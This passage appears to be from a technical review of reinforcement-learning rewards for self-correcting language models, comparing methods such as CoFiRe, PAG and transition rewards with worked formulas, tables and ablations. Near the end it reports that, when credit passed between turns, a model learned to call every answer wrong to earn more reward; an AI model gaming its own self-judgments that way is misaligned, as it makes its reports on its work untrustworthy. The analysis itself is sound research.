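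Rewarding improvement, r2 − r1, is worse because the average reward is the revision gain, ρ − (ρ + δ)a, which falls as first answers get better.

Lin and colleagues call the resulting neglect of the first answer "confidence erosion". By confidence they mean the first answer's measured accuracy, not the model's stated certainty. They studied it in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answered multiple-choice questions about videos. The model gives a first answer after receiving a coarse preview of the video and up to eight sharper frames. It then keeps the answer, re-examines those frames or retrieves others.

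In one case, the opening frames showed two mugshots. The model retrieved more frames, found a third mugshot and corrected its answer. In another, the model correctly answered that the main character had traveled 3,224 miles. It then retrieved a graphic about the American rail network in 1916 that read "254,000 miles" and changed its answer to match.

On 424 questions where the model trained with their method did one round of retrieval, it fixed 56 wrong answers and broke 47 correct ones, a fix rate of about 26% and a break rate of about 22%. At these rates, getting the first answer right would raise the expected final-answer reward by only about half as much as it would without revision.

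To test the effect, Lin and colleagues trained a comparison model with what they call outcome reward. First-answer accuracy did not improve on any of three benchmarks, though it fell only slightly where it changed. It went from 60.4% to 60.3% on Video-MME, stayed at 65.9% on MLVU, and went from 58.3% to 57.9% on LongVideoBench. Final accuracy rose by 0.7 points on Video-MME, 2.3 on MLVU and 3.6 on LongVideoBench.

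This outcome reward added a bonus, c, for each fix to the reward for the final answer. The bonus lowers the value of a correct first answer from 1 − ρ − δ to 1 − δ − (1 + c)ρ, so it may have caused part of the stall. Even after this reduction, the reward for a correct first answer is still positive. Plain two-answer training clearly improved first answers in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, so a smaller penalty for a wrong first answer doesn't always stop first answers from improving.

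Lin and colleagues propose two further causes, both of which arise because the same parameters produce the first answer and the revision. Training on revision can gradually change the model's first answers to questions outside the current batch (drift). It can also push the parameters in the opposite direction to the update that would improve first answers (interference). SCoRe's separate rewards would not prevent drift or interference.

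### Protecting the first answer

Lin and colleagues' method, CoFiRe, starts by separating the credit. For each question, the model generates eight responses. The tokens of a first answer get the advantage

(1 + λ)(r1 − group mean of r1),

where λ is an extra weight that starts at zero. If four of the eight first answers are correct, a wrong one gets −0.5 even if the model later fixes it. The later tokens have their own reward, which is 1 for a fix, −1.5 for a break and −0.2 for switching between two wrong options. Small adjustments for formatting and effort also apply.

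The weight λ enforces a floor on first-answer accuracy. It rises if accuracy falls more than 10 points below the original pretrained model's on the same questions, and falls again once accuracy recovers. The pretrained model answered 57.9% of the training questions correctly, which puts the floor at about 48%. The full version of CoFiRe samples questions twice as often if the pretrained model got them wrong, which lowers the floor to about 31%, so the floor may seldom have affected training.

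To limit drift, CoFiRe adds a supervised loss on the first answer's option letter. If the pretrained model chose the correct option, the loss trains the new model to choose it too. A KL penalty also keeps that choice close to the starting model's. The supervised loss amounts to extra training on correct answers, so it could raise accuracy even if drift weren't a problem.

The last remedy deals with interference. A gradient gives the direction in which a training objective would move the parameters. Let g1 be the gradient for first answers and g2 the gradient for revision. If they conflict, meaning that g1 · g2 is negative, CoFiRe replaces g2 with

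g2 − [(g2 · g1)/(g1 · g1)]g1.

This removes only the part of g2 that points against g1. For instance, if g1 is (1, 0) and g2 is (−0.5, 1), the corrected g2 is (0, 1). With exact gradients and a small enough step, revision training can't slow improvement in the first-answer objective on that batch. Computing both gradients in full is computationally demanding, so Lin and colleagues estimate the conflict from 16 small groups of parameters and give the first-answer objective more weight to compensate. The guarantee doesn't strictly cover this approximation.

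| Test | Before RL, first | Before RL, final | Outcome reward, first | Outcome reward, final | CoFiRe, first | CoFiRe, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 60.4% | 60.1% | 60.3% | 60.8% | 64.2% | 64.5% |
| MLVU | 65.9% | 65.5% | 65.9% | 67.8% | 69.9% | 71.2% |
| LongVideoBench | 58.3% | 57.6% | 57.9% | 61.2% | 62.3% | 65.2% |

Compared with outcome reward, CoFiRe raised average first-answer accuracy by 4.1 points and average final accuracy by 3.7. Its revision gain was smaller on every test, so choosing the model with the larger gain would have selected the less accurate one each time. CoFiRe's average final accuracy of 67.0% was also 1.7 points above the best published result for a model of this size in Lin and colleagues' comparison. That comparison is less direct because the other systems used different numbers of video frames.

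Lin and colleagues added the parts one at a time and measured the effect on Video-MME.

| Version | First answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 60.3% | 60.8% |
| Separate credit added | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| Supervised loss added | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| Accuracy floor added | 62.4% | 62.2% |
| KL penalty on the option letter added | 62.3% | 62.3% |
| Separate values for fixes, breaks and changed wrong answers added | 62.0% | 62.3% |
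| Gradient protection added | 63.2% | 63.4% |
| KL penalty on later stages and more difficult questions added | 64.2% | 64.5% |

Separate credit accounted for 0.7 points of the 3.9-point improvement in first-answer accuracy. This supports the idea that the reward discount does some harm, but most of the improvement came from other changes. The floor added almost nothing. The supervised loss and the extra difficult questions might have helped even a model that never revised its answers.

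Lin and colleagues ran each configuration only once. Video-MME has 2,700 questions, so 0.7 points is about 19 questions, and a second run could easily change the order of the smaller effects. The overall improvement is more convincing because it was at least three to four points on each of three tests. But all three tests used the same model and multiple-choice questions about videos, and the model could look for new evidence before revising. The results may not hold for a text model that can only reread its own answer.

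### Several revisions of one first answer

Tang and colleagues isolated the credit for revision by changing how they sampled responses. Ordinary group-relative training samples eight responses to a question, each with its own first answer. In shared-first-answer sampling, the model writes one first answer and then eight different revisions of it, and is trained only on the revisions.

Because r1 is the same for the whole group, it cancels out of the advantages, as it does with separate baselines for correct and wrong first answers. A model can't gain by writing a worse first answer, since the first answer receives no credit. The baseline also reflects how hard that first answer is to revise. Without a bonus, if two of eight revisions fix a wrong answer, each fix has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has −0.25. If seven of eight keep a correct answer, the one revision that breaks it has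 an advantage of −0.875. However, the model trains on revising only one first answer per question in each batch.

After this stage, Tang and colleagues trained both answers together, again basing the reward only on the second. The order resembles SCoRe's two stages, but the sampling replaces the KL penalty on the first answer. They also tried a mixed version that used half the examples to train single answers and half to train revisions. The "average change" in the table covers only charts for which both programs ran.

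| Training | First score | Second score | Average change | Charts improved | Charts made worse | Code repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers together | 81.8 | 83.9 | +0.21 | 3.4% | 2.6% | 46.9% |
| Mixed single answers and revisions | 82.7 | 83.4 | +0.05 | 2.7% | 1.6% | 63.0% |
| Shared first answer | 79.8 | 82.6 | +0.72 | 14.4% | 8.4% | 16.8% |
| Shared first answer, then both together | 83.7 | 86.0 | +0.55 | 12.1% | 8.2% | 21.6% |

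Shared sampling made the model revise much more often, and its revisions improved more charts than they damaged. The first-answer score also rose, from 75.2 before reinforcement learning to 79.8, although training didn't reward first answers directly. The second stage then raised the scores for both first and revised answers, and the model kept most of its tendency to revise. When Tang and colleagues added the improvement bonus and half the first score to the reward in that stage, the model repeated its code 81.1% of the time and revision no longer helped.

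The two-stage version had the highest final score, but its extra round of training may account for some of its lead. Much of the apparent gain from revision came from repairing programs that had crashed. When both the original program and its revision ran, the average gain was about half a point out of 100.

The finished system, which also used another model's ratings as a reward, scored 83.5 on its first program and 84.8 on its second. A model that Tang and colleagues trained to write only one program scored 84.3. On a separate rating of overall visual similarity, the second program scored 84.7 and the single-program model scored 83.7. These gains of 0.5 and 1.0 points required writing a second program after seeing the chart produced by the first.

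## How heavily should breaking a correct answer be penalized?

In theory, a designer who cares only about accuracy has no reason to penalize breaks more heavily than a final-answer reward does, because breaking one correct answer cancels the gain from fixing one wrong answer. A heavier penalty makes sense if a break harms the user more than a fix helps, or if the model changes its answers too readily. Several published rewards use a moderately heavier penalty. When one team raised its penalty further, the model looked for new evidence less often and its accuracy fell.

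### The point at which changing an answer pays

Suppose a model has written a first answer that is correct with probability p. If the answer is wrong and the model changes it, the new answer is correct with probability s. If the answer is correct, changing it breaks it. A transition reward gives each outcome its own value: R_kept for a correct answer that stays correct, R_break for a break, R_fix for a fix, and R_wrong for a wrong answer that stays wrong. On average, the two choices earn

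keeping: p × R_kept + (1 − p) × R_wrong

changing: p × R_break + (1 − p) × [s × R_fix + (1 − s) × R_wrong]

Changing earns more when

p/(1 − p) < s × (R_fix − R_wrong)/(R_kept − R_break).

The numerator is what the model gains by fixing a wrong answer, and the denominator is what it loses by breaking a correct one. The four values affect the decision only through these two differences.

Under a final-answer reward, both differences are 1. If s is 0.5, the model should change its answer when p is below one third. Among 90 answers with a one-in-three chance of being correct, about 30 are correct and 60 are wrong, so changing them all breaks the 30 correct ones and fixes half of the 60 wrong ones. The progress bonus gives the same threshold because it scales both differences equally. A model that is worse at finding the right answer should be more cautious, so if s is 0.2, the threshold falls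 to 0.17.

Xu and colleagues use a transition reward that gives 1.0 for a fix, −1.0 for a break, 0.6 for keeping a correct answer and −0.1 for staying wrong. A fix therefore gains 1.1 and a break loses 1.6, which lowers the threshold at s = 0.5 from 0.33 to about 0.26. Between those two values, the reward favors keeping an answer even though changing it would raise expected accuracy. For example, if 100 answers each have a 30% chance of being correct, keeping them all leaves 30 correct on average, while changing them all would leave 35 correct but give a lower total reward.

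These thresholds are calculated from the published weights. They assume the model knows p and s and chooses whatever earns the most reward, but a trained model may do neither.

### How published weights compare

Wan, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *SRPO*, trained models that answer questions about images. Their reward looks like a new weighting, with 0.5 for a fix, 0.25 for keeping a correct answer, nothing for staying wrong and −0.25 for a break. But it equals

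0.25 × [r2 + (r2 − r1)],

which is the second-answer reward with a progress bonus at α = 1, scaled down to a quarter. It gives the same threshold as a final-answer reward. The model also earns 0.5 for a correct first answer.

Two other teams trained models to answer questions about long videos. In CoFiRe, Lin and colleagues subtract 1.5 for breaking a correct answer and 0.2 for switching from one wrong option to another, and give nothing for keeping an answer, right or wrong. In *Reflect-R1*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) give 1 point for a correct final answer and subtract 1 if the final answer is wrong but an earlier one was right.

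The table gives the highest p at which changing the answer raises the expected reward. For Chen's reward, the figures apply when the model's two earlier answers agree.

| Reward | Correct kept | Break | Fix | Wrong kept | Threshold, s = 0.5 | Threshold, s = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Progress bonus, α = 10 | 1 | −10 | 11 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
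| Wan and colleagues | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.6 | −1 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Lin and colleagues | 0 | −1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Chen and colleagues | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

A larger penalty for breaking a correct answer doesn't necessarily make a reward more cautious. The progress bonus has by far the largest penalty, −10, but it also gives +10 for a fix. Lin's reward becomes especially strict when s is low because it also penalizes unsuccessful changes. If s is below one sixth, changing an answer never raises the expected reward, even when the model is certain that the answer is wrong. Han and colleagues' reward is even stricter because it deducts something for every revision, including a fix.

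Wan and colleagues tested their four-value reward by removing it, and the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on five benchmarks fell from 53.5 to 52.0. But the remaining reward scored only the first answer, so a correct second answer earned no credit. The experiment supports rewarding the second answer, but it can't show whether four separate values work better than a plain final-answer reward.

### When a large penalty ends revision

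A model can't perfectly identify which of its answers are wrong, so it can't fix them without risking some breaks. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right at first. It flags 40 answers as possibly wrong, of which 30 are wrong and 10 are correct, and it can't distinguish between them. If it changes all 40 and s is 0.5, so that half of the 30 wrong answers become correct, it makes 15 fixes and 10 breaks, and accuracy rises from 50% to 55%.

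Now let a fix earn 1 and a break cost B, with no reward for anything else. Changing the suspected answers earns

15 − 10B.

The reward for revising is positive only if the penalty B is below 1.5. With B = 2, the model earns −5 by revising and 0 by keeping every answer, so the best policy is never to revise, which gives up the five-point gain. The penalty could be larger for a model that was better at telling wrong answers from correct ones. If it suspected the same 30 wrong answers but only 3 correct ones, revising would earn a positive reward for any B below 5.

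A penalty might also teach the model to judge its answers better, but not once the model has nearly stopped revising, because it then has too few changed answers to learn from.

When Lin and colleagues raised the break penalty in their video model from 1.5 to 2.0, the model used a single round of retrieval on a third fewer Video-MME questions, and its final accuracy fell. Still larger penalties almost eliminated retrieval and lowered accuracy further. Larger penalties for switching between wrong options had the same effect.

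Lin and colleagues had chosen 1.5 with a calculation similar to the one above. They counted outcomes for the model before reinforcement learning and found the break penalty at which its average reward for revising would be zero:

(fixes − 0.2 × switches between wrong options)/breaks ≈ 1.43.

With a penalty of 1.5, the average revision gets a slightly negative reward, so the model has to be a little selective about when it revises to gain anything. With a penalty of 2.0, it has to be much more selective.

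This calibration depends on the questions. After one round of retrieval on Video-MME, the finished model fixed 56 answers and broke 47. With a penalty of 1.5 per break, these revisions would earn a total reward of 56 − 70.5 = −14.5, even before any charge for switching between wrong options, although they added nine correct answers. The ratio of fixes to breaks was probably higher in training, where the extra difficult questions gave the model more mistakes to fix.

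The finished model was also poor at predicting which revisions would help. Lin and colleagues measured this with AUC, the chance that a random case of one kind scores higher than a random case of the other, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The model's stated confidence separated correct first answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.68. A score based on how well the retrieved frames matched each option separated fixes from breaks with an AUC of only 0.53. With signals this weak, a heavier penalty will suppress good revisions along with bad ones.

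It also discourages retrieving new frames, the step that makes fixes more likely. The model fixed 26.3% of its wrong answers when it retrieved new frames and 6.2% when it only re-examined the frames it had. The model chose when to retrieve, so the difference isn't purely an effect of retrieval, but new evidence plausibly raises s and therefore justifies more changes.

The penalty for switching between wrong options can also stop a model from revising. On a question with four options, a model that has ruled out its first answer and guesses among the other three has an s of one third. With a penalty of 0.2, the guess earns an average reward of 1/3 − (2/3 × 0.2) = 0.2. With a penalty of 0.5, the average is zero, although a guess is clearly better than an answer the model knows to be wrong.

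Lin and colleagues report only how often the model retrieved frames and its final accuracy for the larger penalties. These penalties may have kept the model from breaking some correct answers, but if so, the lost fixes outweighed that benefit.

### A moderate penalty in science questions

Xu and colleagues ran the most detailed test of a transition reward with a moderately heavier penalty for breaking correct answers. They trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, to answer science questions and then answer again after receiving a comment. GPT-5.4 wrote the training questions from passages of scientific papers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro discarded those with ambiguous or unsupported answers.

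During training, a program randomly chose a comment that opposed the first answer, neutrally asked for a check, or supported the answer. None of the comments contained information about the question. The model could have learned to change its answer whenever it was criticized if every comment had been critical, or to always keep its answer if every comment had been supportive. Because the tone was unrelated to whether the answer was right, the model couldn't use it to estimate p and had to reconsider the science to earn more reward.

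In one test case, the model was asked how many carbon-13 signals a cubane compound would produce, and it first answered 3. When asked to verify its reasoning, it corrected its overestimate of the compound's symmetry, counted four kinds of carbon in the cage and one in the attached groups, and gave the right answer, 5.

Fixes and breaks have the largest weights because they determine whether revision helps. Keeping a correct answer earns less than a fix, since Xu and colleagues consider it less informative. The penalty for staying wrong is small because the model may not know the answer.

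They tested the models on ChemBench (chemistry), TRQA (biomedical research) and EarthSE (earth science). Fixes and breaks in the table are shares of all questions.

| Model and test | Untrained, fixes | Untrained, breaks | Untrained, final accuracy | Trained, fixes | Trained, breaks | Trained, final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ChemBench | 1.0% | 1.5% | 53.0% | 16.5% | 6.0% | 61.0% |
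| 4B, TRQA | 0% | 1.2% | 23.8% | 18.0% | 7.0% | 35.5% |
| 4B, EarthSE | 0% | 1.6% | 37.6% | 22.8% | 3.6% | 58.0% |
| 9B, ChemBench | 3.0% | 2.5% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 4.5% | 69.5% |
| 9B, TRQA | 1.7% | 2.3% | 31.4% | 14.5% | 5.2% | 41.3% |
| 9B, EarthSE | 3.6% | 3.2% | 44.8% | 13.6% | 4.0% | 56.0% |

Average final accuracy rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for the smaller model and from 45.4% to 55.6% for the larger one. Average first-answer accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points for either model, so almost all of the improvement came from revision. Four other training methods, including reinforcement learning with a final-answer reward, reached average final accuracies of 39% to 42% with the smaller model and 47% to 49% with the larger one.

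The trained models broke more correct answers than the untrained ones in all six comparisons. ChemBench had 200 questions, and the published percentages imply 172 for TRQA and 250 for EarthSE. Across these 622 questions, training raised the smaller model's fixes from 2 to 121 and its breaks from 9 to 33. The larger model's fixes rose from 18 to 84 and its breaks from 17 to 28. The untrained models changed so few answers that they had little chance to break correct ones. A heavier break penalty can make a model more selective about which answers it changes, even as the total number of breaks rises.

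On TRQA, the smaller model broke 12 of its 42 correct answers (29%) and fixed 24% of its wrong ones. Revision still raised accuracy by 11 points because about three quarters of the first answers were wrong. At the same rates, revision would lower accuracy on a test where the model got more than about 45% of its first answers right.

The much larger Qwen3-max received no such training, and revision lowered its TRQA accuracy from 51.2% to 48.8%. Xu and colleagues write in their introduction that 6.98% of its correct answers became wrong, but in their results table that figure is a share of all questions, so its break rate was about 13.6%.

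### What each component added

Xu and colleagues built the 9B system one component at a time. The table shows averages across the three tests, and its fix and break rates are calculated from those averages.

| Version | First answer | Fixes | Breaks | Final answer | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.3% | 2.78% | 2.68% | 45.4% | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Final-answer reward | 44.9% | 3.89% | 3.72% | 45.0% | 7.1% | 8.3% |
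| Transition reward | 45.9% | 7.54% | 3.33% | 50.1% | 13.9% | 7.3% |
| Calibrated weights added | 46.1% | 7.27% | 2.17% | 51.2% | 13.5% | 4.7% |
| More weight on training the second answer | 46.6% | 8.11% | 1.68% | 53.0% | 15.2% | 3.6% |
| Finalization model added | 46.6% | 13.54% | 4.58% | 55.6% | 25.4% | 9.8% |

The largest gain in final accuracy came with the transition reward, but its cause is unclear because the paper gives values for the four outcomes only after calibration. If the earlier version gave +1 for fixing an answer or keeping a correct one, and −1 for breaking an answer or leaving it wrong, the reward would be 2r2 − 1, where r2 is 1 if the revised answer is correct and 0 otherwise. This is a final-answer reward on a different scale. Training that compares rewards within a group of responses and divides by their spread would compute identical advantages from the two rewards.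 The gain must therefore have come from weights that were already unequal or from some other change in the training.

Xu and colleagues argue that a transition reward helps because it varies more within each group, which gives the model more to learn from. But some of that extra variation is unhelpful. Suppose a group of four responses contains two fixes and two correct answers that the model kept. All four revised answers are correct, so a final-answer reward gives each an advantage of zero. The calibrated transition reward has a mean of 0.8, so the fixes get +0.2 and the kept answers get −0.2. Dividing by the spread turns these into +1 and −1. The model then receives a strong signal against keeping a correct answer, even though no other choice would have earned more. This mostly adds noise, as the shared baseline does under the progress bonus.

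Calibrating the weights had roughly the effect predicted from the threshold. Breaks fell by about a third and fixes dropped slightly, as expected when a model becomes more reluctant to change its answers. Final accuracy rose by 1.1 points. Training the second answer with more weight then reduced breaks to 1.68%, below the untrained model's 2.68%.

The last component, a separate model of the same size trained on example answers, reversed that improvement. It reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and chooses the final option. Adding it raised breaks from 1.68% to 4.58% and fixes from 8.11% to 13.54%. Xu and colleagues describe it mainly as a way to put answers in a consistent format. Better formatting could explain some of the extra fixes, but it shouldn't turn correct answers into wrong ones, so the model seems to be answering the question again. The increase in breaks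 therefore can't be attributed to the transition reward.

This component added 5.43 fixes and 2.90 breaks per 100 questions, so it is worthwhile only if a break is less than about 1.9 times as bad as a fix is good. Xu and colleagues' own weights meet that condition, with a break-to-fix ratio of 1.6/1.1, or about 1.5. Where users rely on correct answers staying correct, the version without the component could be the better choice. That version still scored 53.0%, about four points above the best of the other training methods.

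A training shortcut may also have made the models somewhat less willing to revise. To avoid waiting for slow responses, the software stopped each batch when 75% of the second answers were complete. It recorded the rest as if the model had kept its first answer, so the model was sometimes rewarded for keeping a correct answer it had not reconsidered. Final accuracy was 56.4% without a cutoff, 55.6% with the 75% cutoff, and 53.6% with a 60% cutoff. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to having fewer genuine second answers to learn from.

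### Penalizing answers that stay wrong

A designer can also encourage revision by penalizing wrong answers that remain wrong. When Xu and colleagues raised this penalty from 0 to 0.1, the share of questions where revision fixed a wrong answer rose from 3.48% to 5.09%. At 0.4, that share fell sharply and revision broke more correct answers.

The threshold explains part of this. With the other weights unchanged and s at 0.5, the highest p at which changing an answer is worthwhile rises from 0.24 with no penalty to 0.26 at 0.1 and 0.30 at 0.4. A larger penalty should therefore make the model change more answers, which fits the additional breaks. But if the model had changed more answers with the same skill, fixes would have risen too. Xu and colleagues suggest that it overreacted to the comments and changed answers without enough evidence. That accounts for the additional breaks, but not for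 the drop in fixes unless the revisions also became worse. Differences between training runs could also have contributed.

Another approach penalizes repetition instead of wrongness. Liu and colleagues, who trained a model with "try again" messages, subtract an amount proportional to

1 − (number of different answers ÷ number of attempts).

This penalty is 0.8 if a model gives the same answer five times and zero if it gives five different answers. *DRIFT* (2026) uses a penalty of the same form over up to five attempts. Removing it lowered accuracy, the number of different answers the model tried, and the share of initially wrong answers it eventually corrected.

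Penalizing repetition works in Liu's setting because a repeated answer there is always wrong. After a neutral review prompt, the first answer may be correct, so the same penalty would punish the model for keeping a correct answer. Lin's reward instead penalizes switching from one wrong option to another, which discourages the model from guessing when it doesn't know whether its first answer is wrong.

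### Rewarding the model for admitting that it doesn't know

Chen and colleagues give their model a way to avoid guessing. It answers each question about a video in three steps. First, it gives an answer and retrieves some frames. It then answers again using only those frames, without access to its first answer. Finally, it compares the two answers, retrieves more evidence and gives a final answer.

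In the second step, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's best answer has probability q of being correct, answering earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, so it beats abstaining only when q is above 50%. A blind guess among four options earns −0.5 on average. Under an ordinary reward of 1 or 0, the same guess would earn 0.25, and the model would have no reason to abstain.

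Chen and colleagues give an example of what happens without this incentive. A model was asked what ingredient a man took out of a blue box, but the retrieved frame showed only a closed box. The model correctly reasoned that the frame didn't show the answer, then guessed anyway. Such a guess can cause an error in the final step. Answering "I don't know" would have signaled that the model should look for more evidence.

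The penalty for overturning a correct answer applies only in the final step. If the first two answers agree, or the second is "I don't know", the penalty discourages the model from changing its first answer, with a threshold of 0.20 at s = 0.5. If the two answers differ, choosing either one could mean rejecting a correct answer. If the first is correct with probability p1 and the second with probability p2, choosing the first earns p1 − p2 on average and choosing the second earns p2 − p1. The model should therefore pick whichever is more likely to be right, and the reward doesn't favor the first answer when there is evidence against it.

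Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method and tested each version on LongVideoBench.

| Version | First answer | Second answer, from retrieved frames only | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 59.7% | 56.6% | 62.5% |
| No incentive to abstain | 59.2% | 61.2% | 60.8% |
| No penalty for overturning correct answers | 61.8% | 59.2% | 61.3% |
| No second answer | 59.1% | – | 55.9% |
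| All three steps trained together from the start | 61.2% | 57.3% | 61.8% |
| Advantages not separated by step | 62.1% | 57.4% | 61.4% |

Without the incentive to abstain, the second answer was 4.6 points more accurate but the final answer was 1.7 points less accurate. Abstentions count as incorrect when the second answer is scored for accuracy, so lower accuracy at that step isn't necessarily a fault. During training with the incentive, the second answer's accuracy fell at first while its reward rose, as one would expect if the model was replacing wrong guesses with abstentions.

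Revision raised accuracy by 2.8 points with the penalty for overturning correct answers, but lowered it by half a point without the penalty. This 3.3-point gap overstates the benefit because the full method also started from weaker first answers. Its final accuracy was only 1.2 points higher than without the penalty. Chen and colleagues say that without the penalty, the model frequently overturned correct answers, but they don't report fixes and breaks separately for the ablation.

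Removing the second answer hurt revision the most: it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, even though the model could still retrieve evidence before its final answer. The independent second answer therefore seems to have mattered more than either change to the reward. When Chen and colleagues trained all three steps together from the start, the model learned mostly to copy its first answer in the final step, another case of never-revise collapse. They avoided this by training in two stages, much like SCoRe's.

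The gains on Video-MME are harder to judge because the reported final accuracy varies. Chen and colleagues report 63.5% in their main comparison but 61.7% in their analysis of revision, where the first answer scored 60.3%. Lin and colleagues measured 62.6% when they ran the published system.

The method can still fail when the first two answers make the same mistake. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the final step accepted two such answers without investigating further. The reward somewhat encourages this, because it makes the model most cautious about changing an answer when the first two agree. That caution is reasonable if the two answers are independent, but the same model writes both, and it chooses the frames for the second while working on the first.

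## Does it help to make the model judge its answer before changing it?

Judging first usually protects correct answers, because the model can break one only after calling it wrong. It can also keep the model from learning never to revise. In the main comparison, judging first led to final accuracy a little over one percentage point higher than always revising. But the results depend heavily on how training rewards the judgment, and under some rewards the model learned to call every answer correct or every answer wrong.

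### From judgments to fixes and breaks

In verify-then-revise, the model writes a first answer, judges it, and rewrites it only if its verdict is "wrong". The hit rate h is the share of wrong answers that the model calls wrong. The false-alarm rate f is the share of correct answers that it calls wrong. Let s be the chance that rewriting a wrong answer makes it correct, and b the chance that rewriting a correct answer makes it wrong. Then

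fix rate ρ = h × s

break rate δ = f × b

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right at first, then judges 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its correct ones to be wrong and rewrites only those. Suppose also that rewriting fixes half of the wrong answers and breaks half of the correct ones (s = b = 0.5). The model rewrites 12 wrong answers and 8 correct ones, making 6 fixes and 4 breaks, so accuracy rises to 82%. If it rewrote all 100 answers with the same s and b, it would make 10 fixes and 40 breaks, and accuracy would fall to 50%. Even with selective rewriting, doubling the false-alarm rate to 20% would cause 8 breaks and lower accuracy to 78%, below the initial 80%.

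Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning*, measured most of these quantities. Their version of Llama-3-8B got 73.2% of GSM8K problems right at first. It judged 74.0% of its wrong answers to be wrong, along with 20.7% of its correct ones, and it broke 26.3% of the correct answers it rewrote. By the formula, it should break 5.4% of its correct answers, which is 4.0% of all problems, close to the measured 4.1%. The model fixed 34% of its wrong answers, which puts s at about 46%.

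Better judgment would help, but the gains would be limited. On MATH, revision raised the accuracy of another Llama 3 model from 37.1% to 40.3%. When Xiong and colleagues replaced the model's verdicts on its answers with correct ones, accuracy reached 46.8%. The share of problems where revision broke a correct answer fell from 4.0% to zero, and the share where it fixed a wrong answer rose from 7.2% to 9.7%. Even with perfect verdicts, the model fixed only about 15% of its wrong answers.

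### One model in two roles

PAG (Policy as Generative Verifier), the method of Jiang and colleagues, trains one model to answer and to judge. After its first answer, the model is prompted to check the solution step by step, explain any mistake, and then state whether the answer is correct. If it judges the answer correct, the episode ends. Otherwise, it writes a new answer. Training allows at most two answers per problem.

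In one example, the model had to find the remainder when 129³⁴ + 96³⁸ is divided by 11. In its first attempt, it calculated the remainder of 64 divided by 11 as 10 instead of 9, and gave a final answer of 6. The check recalculated the powers and got the correct final answer, 9.

Each correct answer and each accurate verdict earns a reward of 1. A second answer also receives the progress bonus, with α = 1. The turn discount is zero, so the reward for a later answer never counts toward an earlier verdict. The method needs no supervised fine-tuning and no separate first stage like SCoRe's.

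The table compares PAG with plain two-answer training, which always revises.

| Model and test | Plain training, final answer | PAG, first answer | PAG, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 64.0% | 62.2% | 65.2% |
| Llama3-8B, MATH | 35.4% | 35.1% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 81.2% | 80.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Minerva Math | 35.4% | 37.0% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 17.3% | 16.6% | 18.4% |
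| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2025 | 13.8% | 11.4% | 15.1% |

PAG's final answers were more accurate than those from plain training in every row, by 1.1 to 1.8 points. PAG also beat the team's own version of SCoRe on every test except Minerva Math, although the paper describes PAG as best on all of them. On Llama3-8B, PAG's advantage over plain training came from better first answers, since revision raised accuracy by 1.6 points with PAG and 2.1 with plain training.

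PAG can write up to three texts per problem (an answer, a check and a revised answer), so Jiang and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen model to write three answers. This model's final accuracy was 64.5%, which narrows PAG's lead to 0.7 points. PAG wrote fewer texts on average because it stopped whenever it judged the first answer correct.

After training, the smaller Qwen model recognized 65.8% of its wrong MATH answers and 91.2% of its correct ones. The larger one recognized 76.4% and 94.2%. A model can break a correct answer only if it first misjudges it as wrong, so the smaller model can have broken at most 8.8% of its correct answers and the larger at most 5.8%. The paper doesn't report fixes and breaks separately, but given this limit, the smaller model's three-point gain implies between 3 and 8.5 fixes per 100 problems.

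The improvement in judgment is probably smaller than it looks. Before training, the smaller Qwen model labeled only 4.4% of its wrong answers as wrong and 52.9% of its correct answers as correct. If it had always given a verdict, it would have approved 95.6% of its wrong answers but only 52.9% of its correct ones. More likely, many of its checks contained no verdict that the software could read.

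The model's skill at judging carried over to solutions it hadn't written. On the mathematics part of RewardBench, which tests how well a model judges supplied solutions, PAG raised the smaller model's score from 23.9 to 78.5. Training the same model only as a judge raised it to 78.1 when the model judged fresh answers throughout training, but to 72.0 when the answers came from the original model. Training on a fixed set of old mistakes therefore prepares a model less well for judging, as it does for revising.

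### Why judging first prevents collapse

Checking alone isn't enough, since the version that Jiang and colleagues forced to revise whatever its verdict also collapsed. Revising only the answers judged wrong changes how often copying the first answer is rewarded. If the smaller Qwen model always revised, copying would be right about 62% of the time, which is its first-answer accuracy. With the trained judge, the model rewrites about 30% of its answers, and about 82% of those are wrong, so copying would be right only about 18% of the time. Even if every change to a correct answer broke it, changing all the flagged answers would raise accuracy as long as more than about 22% of the wrong ones became correct. Under the same assumption, changing every answer when revision is compulsory would always lower accuracy.

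Some of the benefit remains without the check. Jiang and colleagues let the trained model answer each problem up to eight times without judging any of its answers. As the number of answers rose, its accuracy approached that of the full procedure, so PAG seems to improve revision as well as judgment.

### How credit can corrupt the verdict

When Jiang and colleagues let credit pass between turns, the model learned to call every answer wrong. A verdict of "wrong" leads to another answer, and the reward for that answer counts toward the verdict even if the earlier answer was correct.

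Take a model that is 80% sure of its answer and, when it revises, fixes 20% of wrong answers and breaks 10% of correct ones. If it calls the answer correct, it earns 0.8 on average. If it calls the answer wrong, it earns only 0.2 for the judgment, but the second answer is correct with probability

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76,

for a total of 0.96. With the progress bonus, the total is 0.92, still well above 0.8. A false alarm costs least when the model tends to repeat its answers, because the original answer usually survives.

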